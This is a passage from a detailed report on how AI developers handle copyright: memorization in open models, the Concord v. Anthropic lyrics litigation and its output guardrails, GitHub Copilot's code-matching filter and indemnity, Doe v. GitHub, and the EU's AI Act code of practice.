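The famous passages in the test were out of copyright, but popular song lyrics have the same problem. Fans post them on many sites with different line breaks, missing verses and spelling mistakes. Apertus might therefore have memorized the kind of text GEMA sued over, unless most of those sites had blocked AI crawlers. The good average is weak evidence about the works whose owners are most likely to sue, because the planted passages were mainly obscure.

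The main text of Kandpal and colleagues' paper reports no test of memorization in Comma, although the team repeated some sources many times. Reproducing a memorized novel from 1910 would not infringe copyright, but reproducing a court decision in the public domain could still reveal a witness's name and medical history. The team removed email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, but this would not remove names or medical histories.

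### Who else uses these methods, and why

Leading developers routinely remove duplicates from training data, because repetition also makes models worse. They have adopted opt-outs more cautiously. Fan and colleagues note that AI companies let websites block their crawlers, and that Apple honours such requests for its own models. Deleting copies collected before a website opted out seems to be much rarer.

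There is no public evidence that any leading commercial developer has trained a released model with the Goldfish objective, though they disclose so little about training that one could be using it without saying so. The lost training signal is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Apertus gave up only 2%. A company that keeps its weights private can rely on an output filter instead, as Anthropic did successfully before Judge Alsup. Customers may also want a chatbot that can quote the Constitution exactly, but Hans and colleagues suggest applying the method only to risky sources, which would largely answer that objection. The Munich ruling that a model's parameters can contain copies gives developers a stronger reason to try the method.

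That ruling came two months after Apertus appeared, so it cannot explain the Swiss team's choices, but legal concerns were clearly one of their motives. Two lawyers from the Swiss firm Vischer advised the project. According to the launch statement, reposted on an open-source forum as *Apertus*, the team took account of Swiss copyright and data protection law and the EU AI Act's transparency duties. In June 2026 the project's website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, still advertised a model "built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November a new version of the site listed the same measures under the heading "Responsible at Scale" and did not mention the Act there.

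The team also had other motives. Martin Jaggi, one of its leaders, described the aim in EPFL's *Apertus* as a "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive" model. His colleague Imanol Schlag said that Apertus was not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models (CSCS (2026)). A publicly funded project can accept a weaker model more easily than a company whose customers can switch to a rival. Commercial developers may still give up some ability for safety reasons, for example by leaving cyberattack material out of training.

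Comma's developers cite ethical reasons for avoiding unlicensed text, but they also had a practical one. Researchers who study how training data affects a model need to share that data, and copyright owners had already used takedown notices to force the Pile offline. A company that never publishes its training data doesn't face such notices, so copyright puts the most direct pressure on the developers who are most open about what they use.

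## Filtering song lyrics (Concord v. Anthropic)

While the teams behind Apertus and Comma changed what their models learned, Anthropic has mostly tried to block copyrighted text before it reaches users. A lawsuit over song lyrics has tested that approach for three years. Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over hundreds of songs, including some by Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys. Unlike the plaintiffs in Bartz, they allege that Claude reproduced their copyrighted text for users. Judge Eumi Lee is hearing the case in San Jose.

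### What the publishers say Claude produced

The suit now covers 499 songs. The publishers say Anthropic took the lyrics from existing collections such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and the Pile. Anthropic agrees it trained on the lyrics but says it collected them in web text along with billions of other works, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

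The publishers asked Lee in March 2026 to decide the main issues without a trial. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (Concord Music Group, 2026) sorts Claude's outputs into three groups. Some answered direct requests for a song's lyrics. Others allegedly contained the publishers' lyrics in response to other prompts, as might happen when someone asks for a song about heartbreak and gets lines from an existing one. The rest are "new" lyrics that Claude wrote. The publishers also complain of distorted versions of their songs, according to *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (PayAuthors, 2026).

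A word-for-word lyric is plainly a copy, and a distorted one may infringe too. Copyright does not cover style, so the publishers use Claude's new lyrics mainly to argue that it dilutes the market for their songs.

Anthropic replies that the publishers' own agents wrote the prompts behind many of these outputs. In December 2025 it asked the court to make the publishers hand over their investigators' prompts and Claude's answers, and the publishers called this a third attempt to obtain their lawyers' protected work, Law360 reported. The prompts matter because getting the second half of a song after pasting in the first shows much less than getting the lyrics from the title alone. Anthropic can also argue that a copyright owner who asks for its own lyrics has consented to the copy. But the tests show what any other user could have obtained, and the Munich judges relied on similar tests by GEMA's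 lawyers.

### Four ways to block a lyric

Developers have four main ways to keep a memorized lyric from reaching a user.

Developers can train the model to refuse to reproduce lyrics. After the main training, they train it on many requests for lyrics paired with refusals or short summaries. This changes the weights a little but usually leaves the lyrics in them, so the model may still reproduce them in response to an unusual request.

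Developers can also start every conversation with an instruction telling the model not to reproduce lyrics. The instruction is easy to add and quick to change, but it only works if the model recognises that a lyric is protected, and a persistent user may get the model to ignore it.

A classifier is a separate model that reads the request, the draft answer or both, and estimates the chance that protected lyrics are involved. The system blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more lyrics but also refuses more innocent requests.

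Text matching compares the draft with a database of protected works and blocks any run of identical words above a set length. It rarely blocks text that wasn't copied, but the developer needs a copy of every lyric it wants to block. It also misses translations and altered lines, and the minimum length is hard to choose. A filter that looks for 20 matching words would let through the 15 words of "Männer" that the Munich court protected.

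The public record is clearest about software that screens Claude's answers, which Judge Alsup described in the Bartz ruling. The publishers say that Anthropic's "guardrails" detect prompts asking for their lyrics and notify the company each time. That sounds like a classifier or a matching system, since neither refusal training nor an instruction to the model would notify the company. Anthropic disputes the publishers' account of what it learned from the guardrails.

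The two sides also disagree about when the guardrails began. Anthropic says it has long used them and later strengthened them. The publishers told Lee in 2026 that Anthropic adopted its copyright guardrails only after they sued, but their 2025 complaint alleged that limited guardrails existed before the suit. Both of the publishers' accounts could be true if the early guardrails did little. Each also suited their case at the time, because early guardrails helped them argue that Anthropic knew about infringement, and late ones help them argue that it did not care.

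### The guardrail agreement

The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would bind Anthropic until the case ended. The two sides settled the part of the request about outputs in early January 2025, when Anthropic agreed to maintain the guardrails that keep Claude from reproducing protected lyrics, according to Law360.

The agreement did not cover training, as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* points out. The publishers still wanted an order to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics. Anthropic answered that lyrics are all over the internet, so keeping current and future ones out of its data would be complicated. The RIAA, the record companies' trade body, replied that pirate services had once asked courts to choose between innovation and copyright in the same way, and had lost.

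Lee refused to grant the order in March 2025. She found it too broad and not needed to prevent irreparable harm, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). In a passage Barry Sookman quotes, she also declined to "define the contours of a licensing market" while it was unsettled whether training was fair use.

Anthropic therefore had to maintain a filter but did not have to remove lyrics from its training data. Any lyrics that Claude had memorized could stay in the weights, and the next model could memorize them too. The Munich court later ordered OpenAI to stop both storing the disputed lyrics in its models and reproducing them in outputs.

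### How the guardrails became evidence

Lee also dismissed the publishers' secondary liability claims in March 2025, but let them amend their complaint. They had alleged that unidentified users might ask Claude for lyrics, and she wanted more reason to think that any had. The publishers could not see other people's conversations with Claude, but Anthropic could, and the publishers could use its guardrails to argue that it had looked at them.

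At the time, a company in California could be liable for contributory infringement if it knew of specific infringing material on its system, could take simple measures against it, and continued to provide access. Lee's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lists four of the publishers' allegations about Anthropic's knowledge. They alleged that Anthropic built its first guardrails after finding lyrics in Claude's outputs, collected users' prompts and Claude's answers to improve the guardrails, learned of each prompt that triggered them, and studied how users got around them. On 6 October 2025, Lee held that these allegations were enough to infer actual knowledge.

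Complete Music Update reported that the safety features "prove" Anthropic knew, which overstates the ruling. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Anthropic denied them, and Lee noted that it could contest them later.

The incentive was still perverse. If liability depends on knowledge, a developer that logs every request for lyrics, studies the failures and repairs its filter each month creates evidence for plaintiffs that a developer without logs does not. The same reasoning could discourage a company from studying how people get round its safeguards against other kinds of misuse. In the New York cases against OpenAI, the plaintiffs have sought information about Project Giraffe, the company's internal tool for blocking infringing outputs, according to the law firm McKool Smith.

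Lee let a fourth claim proceed, about how Anthropic cleaned its training data. The publishers allege that Anthropic's founders compared two programs for extracting text from web pages. One, jusText, kept copyright notices, while the other, Newspaper, removed them, which the founders allegedly considered "a significant improvement". US law forbids removing such information with reason to know that doing so will conceal infringement, and Lee found it plausible that Anthropic had done this.

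There is an innocent reason to remove page footers, since a model trained on them will learn to write them. Anthropic now argues that the publishers have not shown that it removed any copyright notice. If the publishers' claim succeeds, developers will have a reason to record each page's author and copyright notice before removing them, which would do more than any output filter to show where training data came from.

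### What Cox changed

The October ruling lost most of its force in March 2026, when the Supreme Court's Cox decision limited contributory liability to companies that induce infringement or tailor a service to it. A company is no longer liable merely because it provides a service knowing that some people will use it to infringe.

According to Anthropic, the publishers dropped both of their secondary claims the night before it filed its brief on 20 April. AI Musicpreneur attributes this to Cox, and the timing fits. But Cox dealt with contributory liability, so it does not fully explain why the publishers also dropped the vicarious liability claim, which applies to a company that profits from infringement it could have stopped. Anthropic still wants Lee to rule on the dropped claims, presumably so that nobody can bring them again.

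Lee paused this case and two related ones for 90 days, partly to deal with the publishers' change of plan, and moved the hearing from July to October, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that tracks AI copyright suits.

Cox both strengthened and weakened the incentive to filter. A developer can now study its filter's failures with much less fear that the study will make it liable for its users' copying. But the old rule also held companies liable if they knew about infringement and did nothing, and that pressure is largely gone. An AI company that does nothing about users' requests for lyrics now faces less legal risk, as long as it does not advertise that its model provides them.

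### Why a developer would still filter

The main remaining reason is direct liability. The publishers say that when Claude produces a lyric, Anthropic has copied it. Anthropic says that the user who typed the request is the direct infringer. If users are the infringers, Anthropic could only be secondarily liable, and the publishers have dropped their secondary liability claims.

In California's federal courts, direct infringement requires volition, meaning that the defendant's own conduct must have caused the copying. For example, the owner of a photocopier does not directly infringe when a customer copies a book on it. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers argue that the guardrails show that Anthropic controls Claude's outputs and so acts with volition.

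The guardrails are an odd basis for this argument, because a copy shop that fits its machines with a device to reject banknotes doesn't become the author of everything else they copy. The publishers have a better argument that the lyrics come from a model Anthropic trained, since Claude's user supplies only a title, while a photocopier's customer brings the book.

In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 partly addresses this problem. It generally prevents a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was at fault, so a factory owner can add a guard to a machine after an accident without giving the injured worker evidence of fault. But the rule allows such evidence to prove control if the defendant disputes having it, and the publishers want to prove control. It is unclear how far the rule applies to a chatbot's filter.

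If Anthropic is directly liable for outputs, the rule of one statutory award per work makes a merely good filter less valuable than it looks. The number of the 499 songs that leak at least once is

$$499 \times \left[1 - (1 - m)^n\right]$$

where *m* is the share of requests that the filter misses and *n* is the number of requests for each song. If users ask for each song 1,000 times and the filter misses one request in 1,000, about 315 songs leak. The filter has stopped 99.9% of the copying but only 37% of the awards. It would have to miss no more than one request in 100,000 to cut the number to about five.

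The award for each song can vary, however, so the total for all 499 could range from about $374,000 at the ordinary minimum to about $75 million at the maximum for wilful infringement. A judge or jury would probably award less against a developer that had tried to stop the copying.

Filters also protect the fair use defence for training, which matters far more to Anthropic than the 499 songs in this case. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both counted the lack of infringing outputs in the developers' favour. Even in Germany, where OpenAI lost a case about nine song lyrics, a filter makes a rights holder's case harder to prove. Some providers also make filtering a condition of their promise to cover a customer's legal costs.

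### The fair use arguments

Both sides refiled fuller public versions of their briefs on 22 September 2026. The publishers want Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed in both training and outputs, and that neither was fair use. Anthropic wants her to rule that the training was fair use.

The publishers rely heavily on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which he based on a photograph. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court held that the portrait's new look did not make this use fair, because photographers also sell portraits to magazines. The publishers say Anthropic's internal records show that it trained Claude on lyrics so that the model could answer requests for them, which would give the copies the same purpose as the originals. Anthropic says lyrics helped teach Claude how language works, for use in science,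 business and education.

The dispute over when the guardrails took effect matters because a company that wanted its model to recite lyrics is unlikely to have built a filter to stop it. Guardrails that worked before the suit would therefore support Anthropic's account, while guardrails added only after the publishers sued would look like a response to being caught. The publishers also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is against the law. His statement makes it harder to argue that users do the copying, but it is not evidence that Anthropic wanted Claude to do it.

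Anthropic had said that it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. In August the publishers replied that it therefore had no justification for copying them, and that Claude's usefulness for coding or drug research had nothing to do with songs.

Any copyright owner could make this argument, because a model trained on billions of works has no particular need for any one of them. If courts accepted it, no developer could ever win. Alsup avoided this problem by asking whether copying on that scale was reasonably necessary. The publishers' case is stronger when they describe lyrics as a category. If lyrics are useful mainly for producing more lyrics, as the publishers say, the model's benefits to coders and chemists are a poor reason to copy them. Anthropic has not had to show publicly how much worse Claude would be without lyrics.

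On market harm, the publishers took up the dilution theory that the authors suing Meta had neglected. They say that AI-generated songs are flooding streaming services and topping the Billboard charts, as The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) reports. They also argue that the harm need only be likely if conduct like Anthropic's became widespread. Anthropic quotes Universal telling investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue".

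That quotation hurts the publishers' case, although a company can suffer a loss and still tell investors that it is too small to matter to the overall business. The publishers' larger difficulty is connecting the AI songs in the charts to Claude, because Suno and Udio generate complete songs, and a song's lyrics could come from one of them, from another chatbot or from a person.

The publishers say they already license lyrics to AI companies. Anthropic says the publishers cannot claim a market for training licences at all, which is the position Chhabria took in Meta's case.

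Music and book trade bodies, including the RIAA and the Authors Guild, filed briefs supporting the publishers. Copyright professors, technology trade groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, supported Anthropic. ChatGPT Is Eating the World discloses that its writer took part in the professors' brief.

### Two hearings and no ruling

Lee heard the arguments on 21 October 2026. The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, or about 650 a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). That figure counts every request, whether or not anyone released the resulting song. Lee asked the publishers to explain how Claude's ability to write lyrics threatened demand for theirs. Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, said that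 the publishers had identified no specific harm from Claude or any other language model.

Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence that day and said "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. She also wondered how to "slice and dice" the case. If she divided it by type of output, Anthropic could win on training and new lyrics but still be liable for word-for-word copies. The amount it owed would then depend on how well the filter blocked those copies.

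On 30 October, however, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She has not yet ruled on either side's motion.

### The second suit

The publishers learned from Alsup's rulings that Anthropic had used BitTorrent to download pirated books. They asked to add a claim about this to their case, but Lee refused in October 2025 (PayAuthors, *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims*, 2026). In January 2026 they filed a new suit against Anthropic, Amodei and Ben Mann, the co-founder who had downloaded LibGen. They allege that the three used BitTorrent to take books of lyrics and sheet music from LibGen and PiLiMi (PayAuthors, *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic*, 2026).

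The second suit covers 20,517 works, about 41 times as many as the first. At the maximum rate for wilful infringement, damages would total $3.08 billion, hence the $3 billion reported in headlines. BMG filed its own suit in March over 493 compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide.

Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the part of the second suit about Claude's outputs, because the publishers had given no example of Claude reproducing any of the 20,517 works. It also challenged the claim about copyright notices. Amodei asked her to dismiss the direct infringement claim against him, saying the publishers had not alleged that he personally copied anything. The publishers answered that he was liable because he had directed employees to copy the works.

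Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November Lee dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei and gave the publishers leave to amend. The piracy allegation against the company probably survives, because Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss it (PayAuthors, *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting*, 2026).

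The missing examples suggest how a filter can be worth its cost. The guardrail agreement was a year old when the publishers filed the second suit, so if the filter was working, examples would have been hard to find. But the publishers may have chosen not to test 20,000 songs. Even a perfect filter would not have helped with the piracy claim, which concerns how Anthropic got the books.

### What a filter refuses by mistake

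Many requests for lyrics are lawful. A user may want the words of "Amazing Grace", which is out of copyright, or help with a song they wrote themselves. A critic may need to quote two lines in a review. A filter that blocks every request containing the word "lyrics" would refuse these requests too.

A more careful classifier can also refuse more lawful requests than unlawful ones, because most requests to a chatbot have nothing to do with protected songs. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot answers a million requests a day and that 1,000 of them would produce protected lyrics. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would refuse 950 unlawful requests and 4,995 lawful ones, so about 84% of its refusals would be mistakes. The developer could run the classifier only on conversations about songs, but it would then miss some of the indirect requests that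 the publishers complain of.

Text matching makes fewer of these mistakes, but it cannot distinguish a critic's quotation from a free copy of the chorus. A filter could satisfy the publishers' complaint about new lyrics only by blocking all songwriting, and most of the blocked songs would be lawful.

The law gives developers a reason to refuse too much. If a chatbot outputs a copyrighted lyric and a court holds the developer responsible, the developer can owe at least $750 in statutory damages, while a user who is wrongly refused has no legal claim and can only switch to another chatbot. Competition for customers limits this, but few users are likely to leave a chatbot because it won't discuss a song.

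A licence that covered outputs as well as training would remove the trade-off for the licensed songs, because Claude could then quote them. An owner would probably charge more for this than for a licence covering training alone, since a chatbot that recites lyrics on request competes with the websites that already pay to display them.

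## Filtering copied code (GitHub Copilot)

Many programmers give their code away under open-source licences, which let anyone copy and change it on certain conditions. One of the most common conditions is attribution, which means keeping the author's name, copyright notice and licence text with every copy. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the world's largest host of open-source code.

GitHub Copilot is a subscription tool that suggests code as a programmer types, or writes it on request. GitHub developed it with OpenAI, using a model trained on billions of lines of public code. If the model has memorized a function, Copilot may reproduce it without the notice its licence requires, and a programmer who accepts the suggestion may unknowingly break that licence.

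### How the filter works

Copilot's duplicate filter is a text-matching system. According to GitHub's documentation, it searches an index of all public repositories (project folders) on GitHub.com for text that matches a suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code. That much text is roughly four lines of code. The surrounding code matters because Copilot often suggests a single line, which could match almost anything on its own. The same line after three copied ones may complete a recognisable function.

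According to GitHub, Copilot shortens or discards a matching suggestion if the customer has set the filter to "Block". Copilot runs other checks at the same stage, including one for unique identifiers, which may also catch some memorized personal data. GitHub says the search for matching code has to cover billions of files in 10 to 20 milliseconds. That leaves little time for anything more complex than looking up exact text.

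GitHub says that fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code. Thurrott's *GitHub Copilot Adds Code Referencing Tool in Beta* reported that GitHub was already giving this figure in August 2023, when it tested a new version of the filter. Copilot had attracted more than a million developers by then, and if each received ten suggestions a day, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 matches a day.

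That figure does not measure the rate of infringement. It includes stock phrases that thousands of projects share and nobody could sue over, and it excludes copies with small changes.

### Showing the source of a match

Blocking is too crude for open-source code, because the programmer may be free to use the code if they credit the author. On 1 November 2022, GitHub conceded in *Preview* (2022) that blocking did not suit every use and promised a tool that would list similar code in public repositories. GitHub (2023) began privately testing the tool, called code referencing, in August 2023 and later released it generally.

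Customers can now allow matches and see the matching code, the file that contains it and the licence, if GitHub can find one. They can then add credit or delete the code. This is closer to what open-source authors asked for than blocking matches is.

Copilot may show the wrong licence. If somebody copied a function into their own project and left out the original notice, the filter may find the copy without identifying the original author. Kandpal and colleagues ran into the same problem, which they call licence laundering, when they assembled training data for Comma.

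### What an exact match misses

Suppose a memorized function contains the line `total = total + price * quantity`, and Copilot writes `sum = sum + cost * count` instead. The two lines do the same thing in the same way. If changes like this occur about every 40 characters, no unbroken stretch of 150 characters matches, so the filter finds nothing, however long the function is. A court might still consider the code a copy, since changing the names does not by itself make it a new work. But copyright would not protect the underlying method, so some of these near-copies are lawful.

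The index is also incomplete. It leaves out private repositories and code published anywhere other than GitHub. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it may lack new code and code deleted before the last refresh. Deleted code is a particular problem because a model that memorized a function in 2021 can still reproduce it after it has been removed from the index.

When Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, code referencing checks only the suggestions the programmer accepts unchanged.

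Coding agents, which can write whole programs with little supervision, make these gaps more important. GitHub's filter partly covers its own cloud agent. When the agent's code matches a public repository, its session log links to the match. But GitHub indicates that some Copilot products do not support blocking matches, and its description of the cloud agent mentions only the log. A programmer who takes suggestions one at a time sees each reference as it comes up. If an agent writes the equivalent of 2,000 suggestions overnight, a 1% match rate would put 20 references in a log that its user may never open.

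### Who pays when the filter fails

In September 2023 Microsoft (2023) promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot services against infringement claims over their output, starting on 1 October.

The promise is an indemnity. It covers a risk that Microsoft's terms otherwise leave with the customer, because Microsoft's disclaimer of ownership of the output does not help if somebody else owns part of it. The customer is also an obvious defendant, because it publishes the copied code and because, since the Cox decision, it has been harder to hold a company responsible for its users' copying.

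Microsoft's *For Online Services* sets the conditions of the promise. Customers must not disable or evade the filters, must have the rights to their inputs, and must not use output that they know, or should know, is likely to infringe. The promise does not cover trademark claims. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* adds requirements for particular products. The strictest apply to Azure OpenAI, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

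| Product | What the matching filter must do | Other required measures |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Block matches, or show them if the customer complies with the cited licences | None |
| Azure OpenAI, code | Block matches, or show them if the customer complies with the cited licences | An instruction to the model to avoid infringement, tests for copied output, and a filter against jailbreaks |
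| Azure OpenAI, open-ended text | Block matches | The same three measures |

Code is probably treated differently from text because matching public code often comes with a licence that the customer can obey, while a passage from a novel rarely does. The jailbreak filter detects attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, so a customer who keeps it on to stay covered also makes misuse unrelated to copyright harder.

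A hypothetical example shows why it makes sense for the provider to carry the risk. Suppose a business using Copilot has a one in 10,000 chance each year of facing a claim that costs $2 million. One claim could ruin the business, but its expected loss is $200 a year, too little to justify indexing all the public code on GitHub. GitHub counted more than 27,000 organisations using Copilot in 2023. A provider that defended them all would expect about 2.7 claims a year, costing about $5.4 million. A filter that prevented nine in ten of those claims would save it nearly $4.9 million.

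A customer who turns the filter off and ignores the licences takes back the risk of a $2 million claim in exchange for less than 1% more suggestions, which few companies' lawyers would accept. But a customer who keeps the filter on has little reason to look for the near-copies it misses, since Microsoft will pay for claims over those too.

GitHub has gradually loosened the conditions on its promise to defend Copilot's business customers. Its *Updates to Customer Terms* records that it removed a dollar limit on that promise in March 2023. That June it stopped requiring customers to use every filter and required only that they set the duplicate filter to "Block". In September 2024 it replaced that condition with a reference to Microsoft's list, which now lets customers comply with the licences instead of blocking duplicates. In July 2025 it extended cover to products still in testing, though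 GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) notes that the change did not affect individual users.

### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in federal court in California. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, and said that Copilot reproduced it without the credit those licences require. In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed many of their claims, including one for fraud, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. After further rounds of litigation, two claims for breach of contract survived, along with a dispute over copyright notices.

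The dispute concerned Section 1202(b) of the US copyright statute, which bans removing copyright information, including licence terms and authors' names. The music publishers also invoke this ban against Anthropic. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. If a million users each received one uncredited copy and a court counted each copy as a violation, the minimum damages would be $2.5 billion.

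In June 2024 Tigar dismissed this claim too, because the programmers had not met the identicality requirement. Sinatra (2024), in *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, explains that under this rule the work missing its copyright information must be identical to the original. The programmers' examples were only "essentially verbatim". Copilot's filter blocks exact matches, and under this rule the near-copies that get past it would not have supported the claim.

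The appeal ended on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of harm, but upheld the dismissal because Copilot creates new works that never contained the notice, and so does not "remove or alter" anything. On this view, someone who recites a chapter from memory without naming the author has not removed the author's name. Even an exact copy would then fall outside the section.

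That fits the statute's wording better than its purpose. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes the section as requiring copies of a work to include its copyright information, so that users know the terms. A programmer who receives uncredited code from Copilot knows no more about its terms than one who receives a file with the notice removed.

The ruling is narrower than some of its supporters suggest. The judges declined to consider whether the companies had stripped notices from the code before training on it, because the programmers had not properly preserved that argument. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), from a technology trade group that filed a brief in the appeal, nevertheless announced in its title that the court had saved AI training. Anthropic cited the decision to Judge Lee the day after the ruling, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe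 v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). But the publishers accuse Anthropic of stripping notices from its training data, which is the question the judges left open.

The appeal did not cover the two contract claims, which remain in Tigar's court. Such claims could also affect Copilot's customers. Microsoft promises to defend customers against intellectual property claims, but a programmer whose licence was ignored could sue for breach of contract instead, which the promise may not cover.

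### Which came first

GitHub introduced the blocking filter in June 2022, about five months before the programmers sued, so the lawsuit cannot have caused it. GitHub had also announced code referencing before they sued. Fear of a lawsuit may still have played a part, as it probably did when Anthropic began buying books. GitHub says it added code referencing because developers wanted to know when a suggestion matched public code.

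The lawsuit is a more plausible influence on the indemnity. GitHub removed the dollar limit about four months after the programmers sued and two months before Tigar's first major ruling, and it extended the change to existing customers. Business customers who had read about the case had good reason to ask who would pay if somebody sued them. But GitHub was also trying to sell Copilot to large companies, whose lawyers would probably have asked the same question even without the lawsuit.

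## Disclosing training data (the EU code of practice and New York Times v. OpenAI)

GitHub can show Copilot customers which public file a suggestion matches because the code it searches is already public. An author who wants to know whether a chatbot was trained on a particular novel usually has no public data to search. European law now requires developers to publish an outline of their training data, which gives the public a little information about many models. In the United States, an author normally has to sue to get information. A judge can then order the developer to hand over much more detailed records, but often only the author's lawyers can see them, and this happens years later and only for the few companies that are sued.

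The EU's AI Act places two copyright duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, like GPT-4 or Claude) in the EU. The company must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining, and it must publish a summary of its training content. Companies can show that they meet the first duty by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. They must publish the summary whether or not they follow the code.

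### The five copyright measures

Under the first measure in the code's copyright chapter, a signatory must put its copyright policy in a single document, keep it current and make particular staff responsible for it. The drafters only encourage signatories to publish a summary of the policy, so authors may never see it.

In the second measure, on lawful crawling, signatories promise not to get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and to keep their crawlers off websites that European courts or public authorities recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. This might not have stopped Anthropic from taking books from LibGen, because the measure covers web crawlers and Anthropic used BitTorrent. EU law would still have been an obstacle, because its exception for text and data mining requires lawful access to the work.

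Under the third measure, signatories' crawlers must obey robots.txt and other widely accepted machine-readable opt-outs. Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and let rights holders sign up for updates. The measure does not require them to do what the Apertus team did and delete pages from sites that object later. It also covers only crawlers that a signatory runs or has someone run for it. It does not cover downloading an existing archive such as Common Crawl, although copyright law still applies to the downloaded material.

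Publishers may also fear that blocking a search company's AI crawler will remove them from its search results. The code encourages search companies to prevent this but does not require it.

The fourth measure requires signatories to adopt "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users in the documentation. The measure applies even when another company builds the model into its own product, so a filter on the developer's own chatbot is not enough. A developer that publishes its weights would probably have to reduce memorization in the model itself, as Meta tried to do with Llama.

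Finally, signatories must name a contact for rights holders and deal with their complaints within a reasonable time. A complaint must allege that the company broke one of its commitments, so a novelist who only wants to know whether a model was trained on her book has no right to an answer.

The drafters acknowledge that a company can follow the code and still infringe copyright. Signing the code makes it easier to satisfy the AI Act but doesn't protect against a case like GEMA's.

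### What the public summary reveals

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, and gives the types of content and their size within broad ranges. In the second, it describes its sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. In the third, it explains how it processed the data, including how it removed illegal content.

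The most specific item developers disclose is a list of the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that scraped two million websites would list 200,000 of them. A national newspaper would probably find its site on the list, but a poet whose blog was among the other 1.8 million would not. Even the newspaper would learn only that the developer had scraped its site, not which articles it took or how many.

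The Commission says that it balanced rights holders' interests against trade secrets and asked for different levels of detail depending on the source of the data. For example, the law firm Slaughter and May notes that developers can disclose less about licensed data. That seems reasonable for copyright owners, who already know about the licences they signed, but it is less helpful to a researcher who wants to know what the model learned.

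Developers must update a summary every six months if they train the model on more data, or sooner if the change is significant. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including most of the models in the lawsuits described so far, have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. They may also leave out information that they cannot recover without disproportionate effort, for example because they kept poor records, as long as they explain the gap.

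### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path", as Euronews reported.

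Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The law still requires Meta and xAI to have a copyright policy and publish training summaries, but they have to find their own way to prove that the policy is adequate.

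The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

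Many developers had published only sketchy training summaries or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had written to companies that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

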